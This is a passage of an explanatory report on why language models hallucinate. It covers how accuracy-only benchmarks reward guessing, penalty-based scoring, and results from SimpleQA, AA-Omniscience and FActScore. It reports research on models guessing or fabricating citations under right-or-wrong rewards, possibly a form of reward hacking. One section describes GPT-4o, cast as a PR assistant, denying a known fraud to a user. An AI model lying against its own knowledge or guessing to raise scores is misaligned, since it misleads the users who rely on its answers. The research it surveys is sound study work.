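Further training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know a fact, but an accuracy score gives no credit for doing so. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's best guess is right. Under right-or-wrong marking, the expected scores are

$$\text{guess: } p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p \qquad\qquad \text{abstain: } 0$$

Guessing therefore gives a higher expected score whenever $p$ is above zero. Over 3,650 unknown birthdays, a model that guesses would get about 10 right and make about 3,640 false statements. A model that abstains would make no false statements but have lower accuracy.

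Multiple-choice questions strengthen the incentive to guess. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that even a blind guess among listed options raises the expected score, while a guess at an open question helps only if the model has some idea of the answer.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty $L$ for each wrong answer. Answering then beats abstaining only if

$$p - L(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

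| Penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | Expected score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Giving $t$ marks for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. A student who gets 75% credit for "I don't know" should answer only when more than 75% sure.

Some human exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, penalize wrong answers and say so in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for language models. They call a question "open rubric" if the prompt explains how the grader will mark errors and abstentions, and they want to convert existing benchmarks to this format rather than add more separate tests of hallucination. If existing benchmarks don't change, most leaderboards will continue to reward guessing.

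"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten benchmarks that were prominent in mid-2025, taken from four leaderboards. Nine of them, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and the programming test SWE-bench, mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, where a model rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. "I don't know" may still score lower than a wrong answer there, because a reply that doesn't help the user should get a 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations should get a 5 or 6.

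Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their influence. Some less prominent tests, such as BBQ, do accept abstention.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but that metric doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero.

### SimpleQA

The experiments use SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark that records wrong answers and abstentions separately. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,326 short questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. Each question has a single answer that shouldn't change over time. One person wrote each question and its answer, a second person answered it independently, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched. They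 also required at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models to be wrong, so the questions are harder than average for those models. A third person's check of 1,000 questions suggested that about 3% are faulty.

A model judge marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply that contradicts the reference answer is incorrect even if the model hedges. In the original results, GPT-4o had higher accuracy than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (38.2% compared with 28.9%), but it also got more questions wrong (60.8% compared with 36.1%), because Claude declined to answer about a third of them. Any penalty above about 0.38 per error would put Claude ahead. With a penalty of 1, all eight models in the comparison would score below zero, which is worse than a program that always answered "I don't know".

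Wei and colleagues also combined accuracy with the share of attempted questions that a model gets right, using an average called the F-score. This still rewards some guessing. If a model answers $c$ of $n$ questions correctly and attempts $a$, then

$$F = \frac{2c}{n+a}$$

and one more attempt raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above $F/2$. For GPT-4o, with an F-score of 38.4%, guessing pays whenever it is more than about 19% sure. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this kind of loophole and suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers as a way to close it.

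A model's accuracy depends on how readily it guesses, as Kalai and colleagues showed with two smaller OpenAI models. They ran both on SimpleQA, first without a marking rule and then with an instruction to always make a best guess.

| Model | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | No marking rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | No marking rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
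| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without a marking rule, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower score in the first comparison came from abstaining. Abstaining was also the right choice on most of those questions. Guessing raised the share of questions it answered by about 62 percentage points, but the share it answered correctly rose by only about 6. An earlier comparison in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows the same pattern with slightly different figures. There, o4-mini was correct on 24% of questions and wrong on 75%, and a version of GPT-5-mini was correct on 22% and wrong on 26%.

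### A fix that lowers accuracy

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether scoring by accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answers each question twice, then checks whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. The researchers tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of the time. Each cell below shows the score without the check and then with it. The penalised scores subtract 1 for each wrong answer.

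| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalised score, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalised score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

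Subtracting the penalised score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check reduced this share from 28% to 9%, but it also lowered the share of correct answers by 10 percentage points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, even though it removed about two thirds of the errors.

When the prompt stated the marking rule, checking helped on both measures, but the results in the accuracy column come from a different procedure. With no penalty for wrong answers, the prompt instructs the model never to abstain. When its two answers disagree, the model therefore picks the better one instead of abstaining. The column shows that a second attempt can improve accuracy, but it doesn't test whether abstaining can.

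The second column also shows that a penalty is enough to favour the check even if the prompt doesn't mention the penalty. If the prompt does state the rule, a model can adapt to it. A cautious model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large, so it can do well under a penalty without scoring lower when only accuracy counts.

### Did the scoring cause the guessing?

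The theorems apply most directly to pretrained models because they require good calibration, which later training can change. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. If $\delta$ is large, the formulas no longer set a useful minimum error rate for a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models. A system with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid them by saying "I don't know" to any question it couldn't answer with either.

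The theorems also treat a response as either valid or an error. A biography with one false date counts the same as one with twenty, so the results don't predict how many false statements a long text will contain.

The SimpleQA experiment shows which choices a score would reward, but not that scores led developers to make them. OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". It also released GPT-5-mini with a lower SimpleQA accuracy than o4-mini, so accuracy on this test can't have been decisive.

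Changing the reward during training gives better causal evidence. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth. A correct solution earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong solution incurred a penalty that differed between copies. The training was otherwise nearly identical.

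With no penalty for wrong answers, the model almost never abstained and was wrong about 15% of the time. With a penalty of 1, it was wrong less than 2% of the time. It abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones, so it had learned to some extent which puzzles it could solve. A penalty of 20 was too high, and the model abstained on every puzzle.

The same method had a smaller effect on difficult mathematics problems with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of the problems. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that changing the reward for abstaining controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

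So right-or-wrong rewards can cause guessing, at least in small models on logic and mathematics. Companies may use such rewards because of leaderboards, or because right-or-wrong checks are cheap and easy to automate. In the second case, changing the leaderboards might not change the training.

Evidence from writing is less conclusive. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models, taken from different stages of training, on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Citation fabrication rose from 4.8% in pretrained models to 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the fully trained models but not in the pretrained ones.

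We would expect this if training rewarded answers that merely look well sourced. But Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be largest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it wasn't. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including requests for citations they couldn't supply. Naboulsi concludes that proving that the reward caused the rise would require changing the reward during training, as Mohamadi and colleagues did for puzzles and mathematics.

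### Do models follow a stated penalty?

Open-rubric questions are useful only if models can act on the rule. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

In other tests, models responded even less to penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, on tests of mathematics, medicine and science. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and were wrong on more than 10%. A model that is right 90% of the time and never abstains would average −9.1 points per question under a penalty of 100. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models kept answering almost everything as penalties rose. The subject may matter, because a model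 that has worked through a mathematics problem always has an answer to give, but it may have none for a question about an obscure award.

A model that abstains more when the prompt contains a rule may also be reacting to the wording rather than the numbers. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this with 12 versions of small open models on 500 trivia questions. Some prompts stated the rule alone, and others added a line telling the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

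| Prompt | No rule | $t$ = 0.5 | $t$ = 0.75 | $t$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding one line raised abstention by about 70 percentage points, while raising the threshold had almost no effect. Without the line, some models declined questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one. These reversals affected 13.5% of questions on average and 40% for the worst model. A high abstention rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model's abstentions depend on how its chance of being right compares with the penalty.

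Training on the rule helped only partly. Moon trained one model, OLMo 3 7B, to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but over 93% when Moon added an instruction to keep replies to a few words. Training on four thresholds made the model answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same instruction still made it answer when it would otherwise have declined.

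A program outside the model can also compare the model's confidence with the threshold. In Moon's version, the model judges whether its own answer is correct, and the program converts that judgement into a probability and withholds the answer if the probability is below the threshold. When Moon set up the program on questions from the same datasets as the test questions, the models answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 and 4% at 0.9. But when Moon set it up on one trivia dataset and tested it on another with more obscure facts, the program let through so many wrong answers at 0.75 that always abstaining would have scored better.

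Moon tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, so the leading models may follow thresholds more reliably. But Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a penalty, and models can behave very differently when given a rule. GPT-5-mini left 63% of SimpleQA questions unanswered with no rule and 1.5% when told to guess. To learn how often a model makes false statements in ordinary use, evaluators still have to test it without a rule and count its errors.

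Benchmark designers also have to decide how heavily to penalise each error. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift, but under a single penalty both lose the same number of points. *UtilityBench* (2026) is a benchmark designed for errors that do different amounts of harm.

Simpler penalties are already in use. The Omniscience Index has one, and Anthropic has reported a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. But these measures are mostly separate from the main benchmarks, which Kalai and colleagues want to change. Artificial Analysis has partly done this by counting false answers in its main index.

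## Do the models that know the most make the fewest false claims?

The most accurate models don't necessarily make the fewest false claims. A model that knows more facts has fewer gaps to fill with guesses, but a model can also avoid a false claim by admitting that it doesn't know, and some models do this far more readily than others. AA-Omniscience, the test behind the Omniscience Index, measures how much a model knows separately from how readily it admits not knowing.

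### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

*AA-Omniscience*, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis (2025), introduced 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The researchers used an automated system based on GPT-5 to write questions from authoritative sources and remove ambiguous ones. They also tested the questions on leading models to make sure the set was hard.

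Models answer without web search or other tools. They are told to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A model judge then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

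If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of replies in these four groups, in that order, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. If $A$ is the accuracy and $H$ is the hallucination rate, the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly is $(1-A)H$, and the index is $100\,[A-(1-A)H]$.

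At launch, GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model doesn't get right, so it isn't the share of all its answers that are false. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of the other 61% of questions, which is about 49% of the total, so its index was about 39 − 49 = −10.

The judge is instructed to mark "1.5" as incorrect when the right software version is "1.5.0", so some of these "hallucinations" are near misses. It is also instructed to mark a reply as not attempted if the reply says it doesn't know and then names two possible answers, so a model can guess without being marked wrong if it admits that it is guessing.

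### The first results

Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero. The table compares one of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, with three other models. "Definite answers" are replies marked correct or incorrect, and the last three columns are calculated from the first two.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of definite answers | Omniscience Index |
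|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% | −10 |

GPT-5 got more than twice as many questions right as Claude 4.5 Haiku, but it also made more than twice as many false claims. Haiku ranks higher because the index deducts as much for a false claim as it adds for a correct answer. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives Haiku's hallucination rate as both 26% and 28%, but its index would be above GPT-5's either way.

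Haiku avoided many false answers by declining to answer, but its definite answers were still no more trustworthy than GPT-5's. More than half of each model's were wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus had almost as much knowledge as GPT-5 and made far fewer errors, so its answers were more trustworthy.

Jackson and colleagues also compared the Omniscience Index with their firm's general capability index, which then combined ten tests, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored well on general capability but poorly on the Omniscience Index because they often guessed. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that scores well below the leaders on most tests, had a better Omniscience Index than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, which are more capable in general.

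Because of these exceptions, a buyer can't infer one score from the other, but the two may still be related. The researchers compare them using a chart and examples, and don't report a correlation. Some of their other results suggest a relationship. Models that cost more to run generally had a higher Omniscience Index, and among open models, accuracy rose clearly with size, although the hallucination rate didn't consistently fall.

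The rankings also depended on the subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall.

### A year of newer models

Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with an index of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes this mainly to its accuracy, which was 14 points higher than Grok 4's. Later models on the same version of the test varied much more in how often they guessed. The hallucination rates below for the two older Gemini models are calculated from Artificial Analysis' accuracy and index figures of March 2026. The labels in brackets are settings that control how much a model reasons before it answers.

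| Model | Date of result | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | March 2026 | 56% | about 90% | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 55% | about 50% | 22% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | September 2026 | 63% | 51% | 19% | 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | September 2026 | 50% | 15% | 8% | 13% |

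The first two rows come closest to showing the effect of restraint alone. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro got nearly the same share of questions right, but the newer model gave only about half as many wrong answers. An accuracy leaderboard would show the two as nearly equal and rank GPT-5.5 above both, although GPT-5.5 made far more false claims than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Artificial Analysis lists GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the highest accuracy of any model and an index of 20, which implies a hallucination rate of about 86%. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post on arrowtsx.dev, gives the same rate and says GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times more than GLM-5.2, an open model with a rate of 28%. That comparison misreads the rate, which measures how often a model guessed on questions it didn't get right. The number of such questions depends on how much the model knows. If GLM-5.2 got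 30% of the questions right, for example, it would have answered about 20% of all the questions wrongly. GPT-5.5 answered about 37% wrongly, less than twice as many.

Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on the Omniscience Index (42 and 43). According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), they also tied at 53 on the general capability index. Argon answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-6 Astra, and its accuracy was five points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it gave far fewer wrong answers. The near-tie on the Omniscience Index depends on the one-point penalty for each false answer. If the penalty were two points, Argon would score about 35 and GPT-6 Astra about 25. With no penalty, GPT-6 Astra would lead by 13 points.

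### The revised test

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, and corrected some ambiguous or wrong ones. Most models score lower on the new set, so results from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first in both accuracy and net score (formerly called the Omniscience Index). The Gemini figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Fable's hallucination rate and Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy are calculated from their other scores.

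| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of definite answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% | 46 |

The model that knows the most still doesn't make the fewest false claims. Fable's accuracy was 31 percentage points higher than Argon's, but it gave about six times as many wrong answers. Of the two Gemini models, Carbon knows more than Argon and also makes more false claims, though the differences are smaller.

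Fable made fewer false claims than Opus 5.5, even though its hallucination rate was higher. It guessed on a larger share of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, but there were far fewer of them. So greater knowledge reduces false claims if a model's tendency to guess stays about the same.

Whether Fable or Carbon is the better choice depends on how much harm a false answer does. Fable scores higher at the test's standard penalty of one point. The two would tie at a penalty of just under three points, and Carbon would score higher at any penalty above that.

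The lowest hallucination rates can also be misleading. LFM3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8%. On the old version in September 2026, another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and be useless. Its index of zero would have put it fourth among the 36 models at launch, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest a smaller penalty for wrong answers as one remedy.

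Faulty questions also affect the rate, especially for models that know a lot. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, the share estimated for SimpleQA, the judge would mark a model incorrect on those questions even if it gave the true answers. The rate is calculated over only the questions not marked correct, which are 21% of the total for a model with 79% accuracy. The faulty 3% would therefore account for about 14 percentage points of that model's rate, but only about 5 for a model with 39% accuracy. Part of Fable's high rate could reflect errors in the test.

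### Is the gap closing?

The gap between models' knowledge and their restraint in guessing has narrowed, but the companies have improved in different ways. Anthropic's gain came from knowledge, as accuracy rose from 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus to 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 a year later. The share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 31% to 12%, even though the share of wrong guesses among questions the model didn't get right rose from 48% to about 57%. Google improved mostly through restraint, since Gemini 4 Argon was slightly less accurate than Gemini 3 Pro on the original test but guessed far less often. OpenAI's leading models improved on both measures between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

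The change of questions complicates the comparison of Anthropic's models, but the new questions are harder, so the improvement is probably larger than it looks. Hallucination rates are harder to compare across versions, because each model's rate covers only the questions it got wrong or did not answer, and these differ between models.

Gemini 4 Carbon shows that a model can be highly capable without guessing often. At its release in October 2026, it led the general capability index with 59 points and had a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57, and both had hallucination rates of 50% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Fable took the lead in November with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Among these leading models, a high score on the capability index is therefore a poor guide to how often a model guesses.

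The index even favours restraint slightly, because the hallucination rate now counts for 5% of it. Carbon's lower rate gave it about two points over Opus 5.5, more than its overall lead of one point, so Opus 5.5 would probably have come first without that component.

A single model's hallucination rate can also vary with its reasoning setting. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11% at high reasoning and 4% at medium. More reasoning might give a model more material to build an answer when it should have declined to give one, though these two figures alone can't establish the cause. Anyone quoting a model's hallucination rate needs to name the reasoning setting.

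All of these figures come from short answers to hard questions, with a prompt that tells the model to say when it doesn't know the answer. They don't show how often a model makes false claims without that instruction, or in longer conversations such as those in the HalluHard benchmark.

### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI had reported the same tension between knowing more and claiming more before AA-Omniscience existed. Its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, a safety report, gives results on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people, with publicly available answers. Both models, like their predecessor o1, reason at length before they answer.

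| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate on PersonQA |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

This hallucination rate appears to be a share of all questions, unlike AA-Omniscience's, though the card doesn't give the denominator. If so, o1 left 37% of the questions without a definite answer and o3 only 8%. From o1 to o3, correct answers rose by 12 percentage points and wrong answers by 17, so false claims made up most of the net increase in definite answers.

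The AA-Omniscience formula would give rates of about 30% for o1 and 80% for o3. The o3 rate is close to GPT-5's 81%, though GPT-5 answered different questions. OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, and that finding the cause would take more research. It attributed o4-mini's result to the smaller model's more limited knowledge of the world. PersonQA therefore shows that greater knowledge can come with either fewer errors or more, since o4-mini knew less than o1 and made more errors, while o3 knew more than o1 and also made more errors.

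OpenAI ran another experiment for the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. It took questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, and deleted the images from the prompts. A good reply would point out that the chart was missing. The older model, o3, gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

When the images were included, o3 and GPT-5 had similar accuracy on CharXiv's reasoning questions, about 79% and 81%. Those scores don't show that one of the models would usually describe a chart it hadn't received.

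GPT-5 made up an answer for only 9% of the deleted charts, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the AA-Omniscience questions it failed to get right. The second test is harder because nothing in a question about an obscure court case shows whether the model learned the answer in training, whereas a prompt shows whether it contains an image. A developer can apparently fix one kind of invention and leave another almost untouched, so a low hallucination rate on one test is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

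### Wrong answers and lies

None of these tests shows whether a model believes its false claims. A wrong answer on AA-Omniscience might be a sincere mistake, because the model learned something false, or a guess that reflects no belief. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, it had no stable belief to misreport. By the MASK benchmark's definition, a model lies only if it contradicts its own belief in order to convince someone.

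Ren, Agarwal and colleagues looked for such cases by writing prompts that pressure a model to make false claims. In one example, GPT-4o plays an assistant to the public relations team of Fyre Festival, a 2017 music festival whose organiser went to prison for fraud. A user asks whether customers were scammed, and the model denies it. When the researchers ask neutrally, the model acknowledges the fraud, so it had the right information when it gave the false answer.

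A better-informed model has more true beliefs, but it can still contradict them when its instructions reward a falsehood. In the study, accuracy could therefore rise with computing power while honesty under pressure fell.

The role the model had been given does not excuse its false answer, because the user in the example asked a sincere question about a real event and the model could have avoided answering falsely.

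More knowledge and a greater willingness to say "I don't know" are therefore not enough to prevent lies. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues tried instructing models to be honest and changing the internal activity of some smaller models. Both methods made models more honest, but neither stopped them from lying.

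## How often are long answers and conversations wrong?

Unlike a short answer, which is usually either right or wrong, a long answer tends to mix true statements with false ones. When researchers checked ChatGPT's biographies against Wikipedia in 2023, they counted an average of 4.4 claims per sentence. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported only some of the claims. A single mark for the whole text would hide that mixture, so researchers check long answers claim by claim.

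### Splitting a text into claims

The method has four steps:

1. Split the text into atomic claims, each stating one piece of information.
2. Look for evidence on each claim in a trusted source, such as Wikipedia or the web.
3. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total.

Reply A about Jupiter got full marks for its final answer, but its explanation contains about five claims: Jupiter rotates faster than any other planet, one turn takes about four hours, Jupiter is the lightest giant planet, light planets always spin fastest, and Jupiter's lightness explains its speed. Only the first is true, so the explanation scores 20%, while Reply D's scores 100%. A checker who merged the last two claims would give Reply A 25%, so the score depends a little on how finely the checker divides the text.

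Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned this method into a metric. If $A_y$ is the set of claims in answer $y$ and $C$ is the trusted source, the answer's score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average over all the prompts it answers. Prompts it declines don't count.

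The researchers asked three products for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. One group of freelancers split the answers into claims, and another compared the claims with Wikipedia. The last two columns below are recalculated to exclude prompts that a product declined.

| Product | Claims per biography | Supported (FActScore) | Unsupported | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.5% | 43.4% | 14.1% |
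| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 58.3% | 32.1% | 9.7% |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 71.5% | 12.2% | 16.3% |

More than half of PerplexityAI's shortfall came from irrelevant material, which it often copied from search results, rather than from unsupported claims. This helps explain why its score looks low for a system that could search the web.

The metric rests on three assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, also states: whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies fit the first and third assumptions fairly well. The second is more doubtful, since a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death.

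FActScore also measures whether Wikipedia supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true. For example, a claim that an actor had given money to charity failed because his page didn't mention any donations, though he may have made some.

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three products also made more errors towards the end of a biography than at the start. Min and colleagues suggest that the opening facts, such as nationality and profession, are more common in training data, and that early errors lead to later ones. A test that asks for only one short answer can't detect the increase in errors over a long answer.

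### From wrong claims to wrong answers

A low error rate per claim can still leave most long answers with a mistake in them, because small risks add up over many claims just as they do over repeated attempts at a question. If 30 claims are each right 97% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is free of error is

$$0.97^{30} \approx 0.40$$

so about 60% of such answers contain at least one error.

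| Chance that each claim is right | 10 claims | 30 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% | almost 0% |
| 97% | 74% | 40% | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

Errors also cluster within a text, since a model that confuses two people with the same name will get the birthplace, education and career wrong together. If the 30 claims formed ten independent groups of three, each all right or all wrong, about 74% of answers would be free of error at 97% accuracy per claim, but every answer with an error would have at least three.

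OpenAI publishes error rates per claim and per response for prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. According to AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, about 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. For GPT-5 Thinking, the rates were 1.1% and 7.3%. If errors were independent, these rates would imply about seven claims per response. The responses probably contained more claims than that, with errors that clustered or were too minor to count in the per-response rate.

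### Why precision rewards saying little

FActScore measures precision, the share of a text's claims that have support. It doesn't measure recall, the share of the facts a reader needs that appear in the text. A text that says only "Mary I was Queen of England" makes one true claim, so it scores 100%. Min and colleagues show a longer, high-precision biography of Mary that says she lost her place in the line of succession but never explains how she got it back and became queen.

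Precision doesn't measure how many claims a model makes. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two small models from 2023, both scored around 40%, but Alpaca's biographies averaged 17 claims and Vicuna's 46. A typical Alpaca biography therefore had about 7 supported claims and 10 others, while a typical Vicuna biography had about 18 and 27, more than twice as many of each. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the number of claims and the share of declined prompts next to the score. On that fuller comparison, GPT-4 did better than ChatGPT because its precision was similar but it made 61 claims per biography instead of 37.

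Recall is harder to measure because someone has to decide what a good answer should have included. That might be possible for a biography of a queen, but there is no agreed list of what an answer to "explain how survival analysis works" should cover.

### Automatic checkers

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version. A program retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and a language model labels each claim as supported or unsupported by them. Without the passages, ChatGPT labelled about 90% of the claims in its own biographies as supported, compared with 58% for human checkers. The best version that used passages came within two percentage points of the human score for each product.

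An evaluator can get the average right while misjudging individual claims. ChatGPT with retrieval judged single claims better than a smaller model did, but most of its mistakes were in the same direction, accepting claims that Wikipedia didn't support. The smaller model, combined with a second method, made more mistakes, but they largely cancelled out, so its average was usually closer to the truth.

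LongFact, a 2024 benchmark of questions that call for detailed answers, extended the method beyond biographies. Its checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), uses Google instead of Wikipedia. As *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own. It then searches five times for each claim, basing each later query on the earlier results, and decides whether the results support the claim.

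SAFE checks claims against only the short snippets on a search results page, not the full pages. It may therefore reject a true claim if the evidence is in a table deep inside a report, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

### Short answers and long answers from the same models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company used its own checker to test GPT-5 on questions from LongFact and FActScore. OpenAI's o3 model lists the factual claims in an answer, and then other copies of o3 search the web and mark the claims, in batches of ten, as true, false or unsure.

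The same report gives SimpleQA scores, so readers can compare accuracy on short questions with errors in long answers. The long-answer rates below are the share of claims that are hallucinated. They come from two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The LongFact columns cover questions about specific things, such as people and places.

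| Model | SimpleQA accuracy, no search | LongFact errors, no search | FActScore errors, no search | LongFact errors, with search | FActScore errors, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
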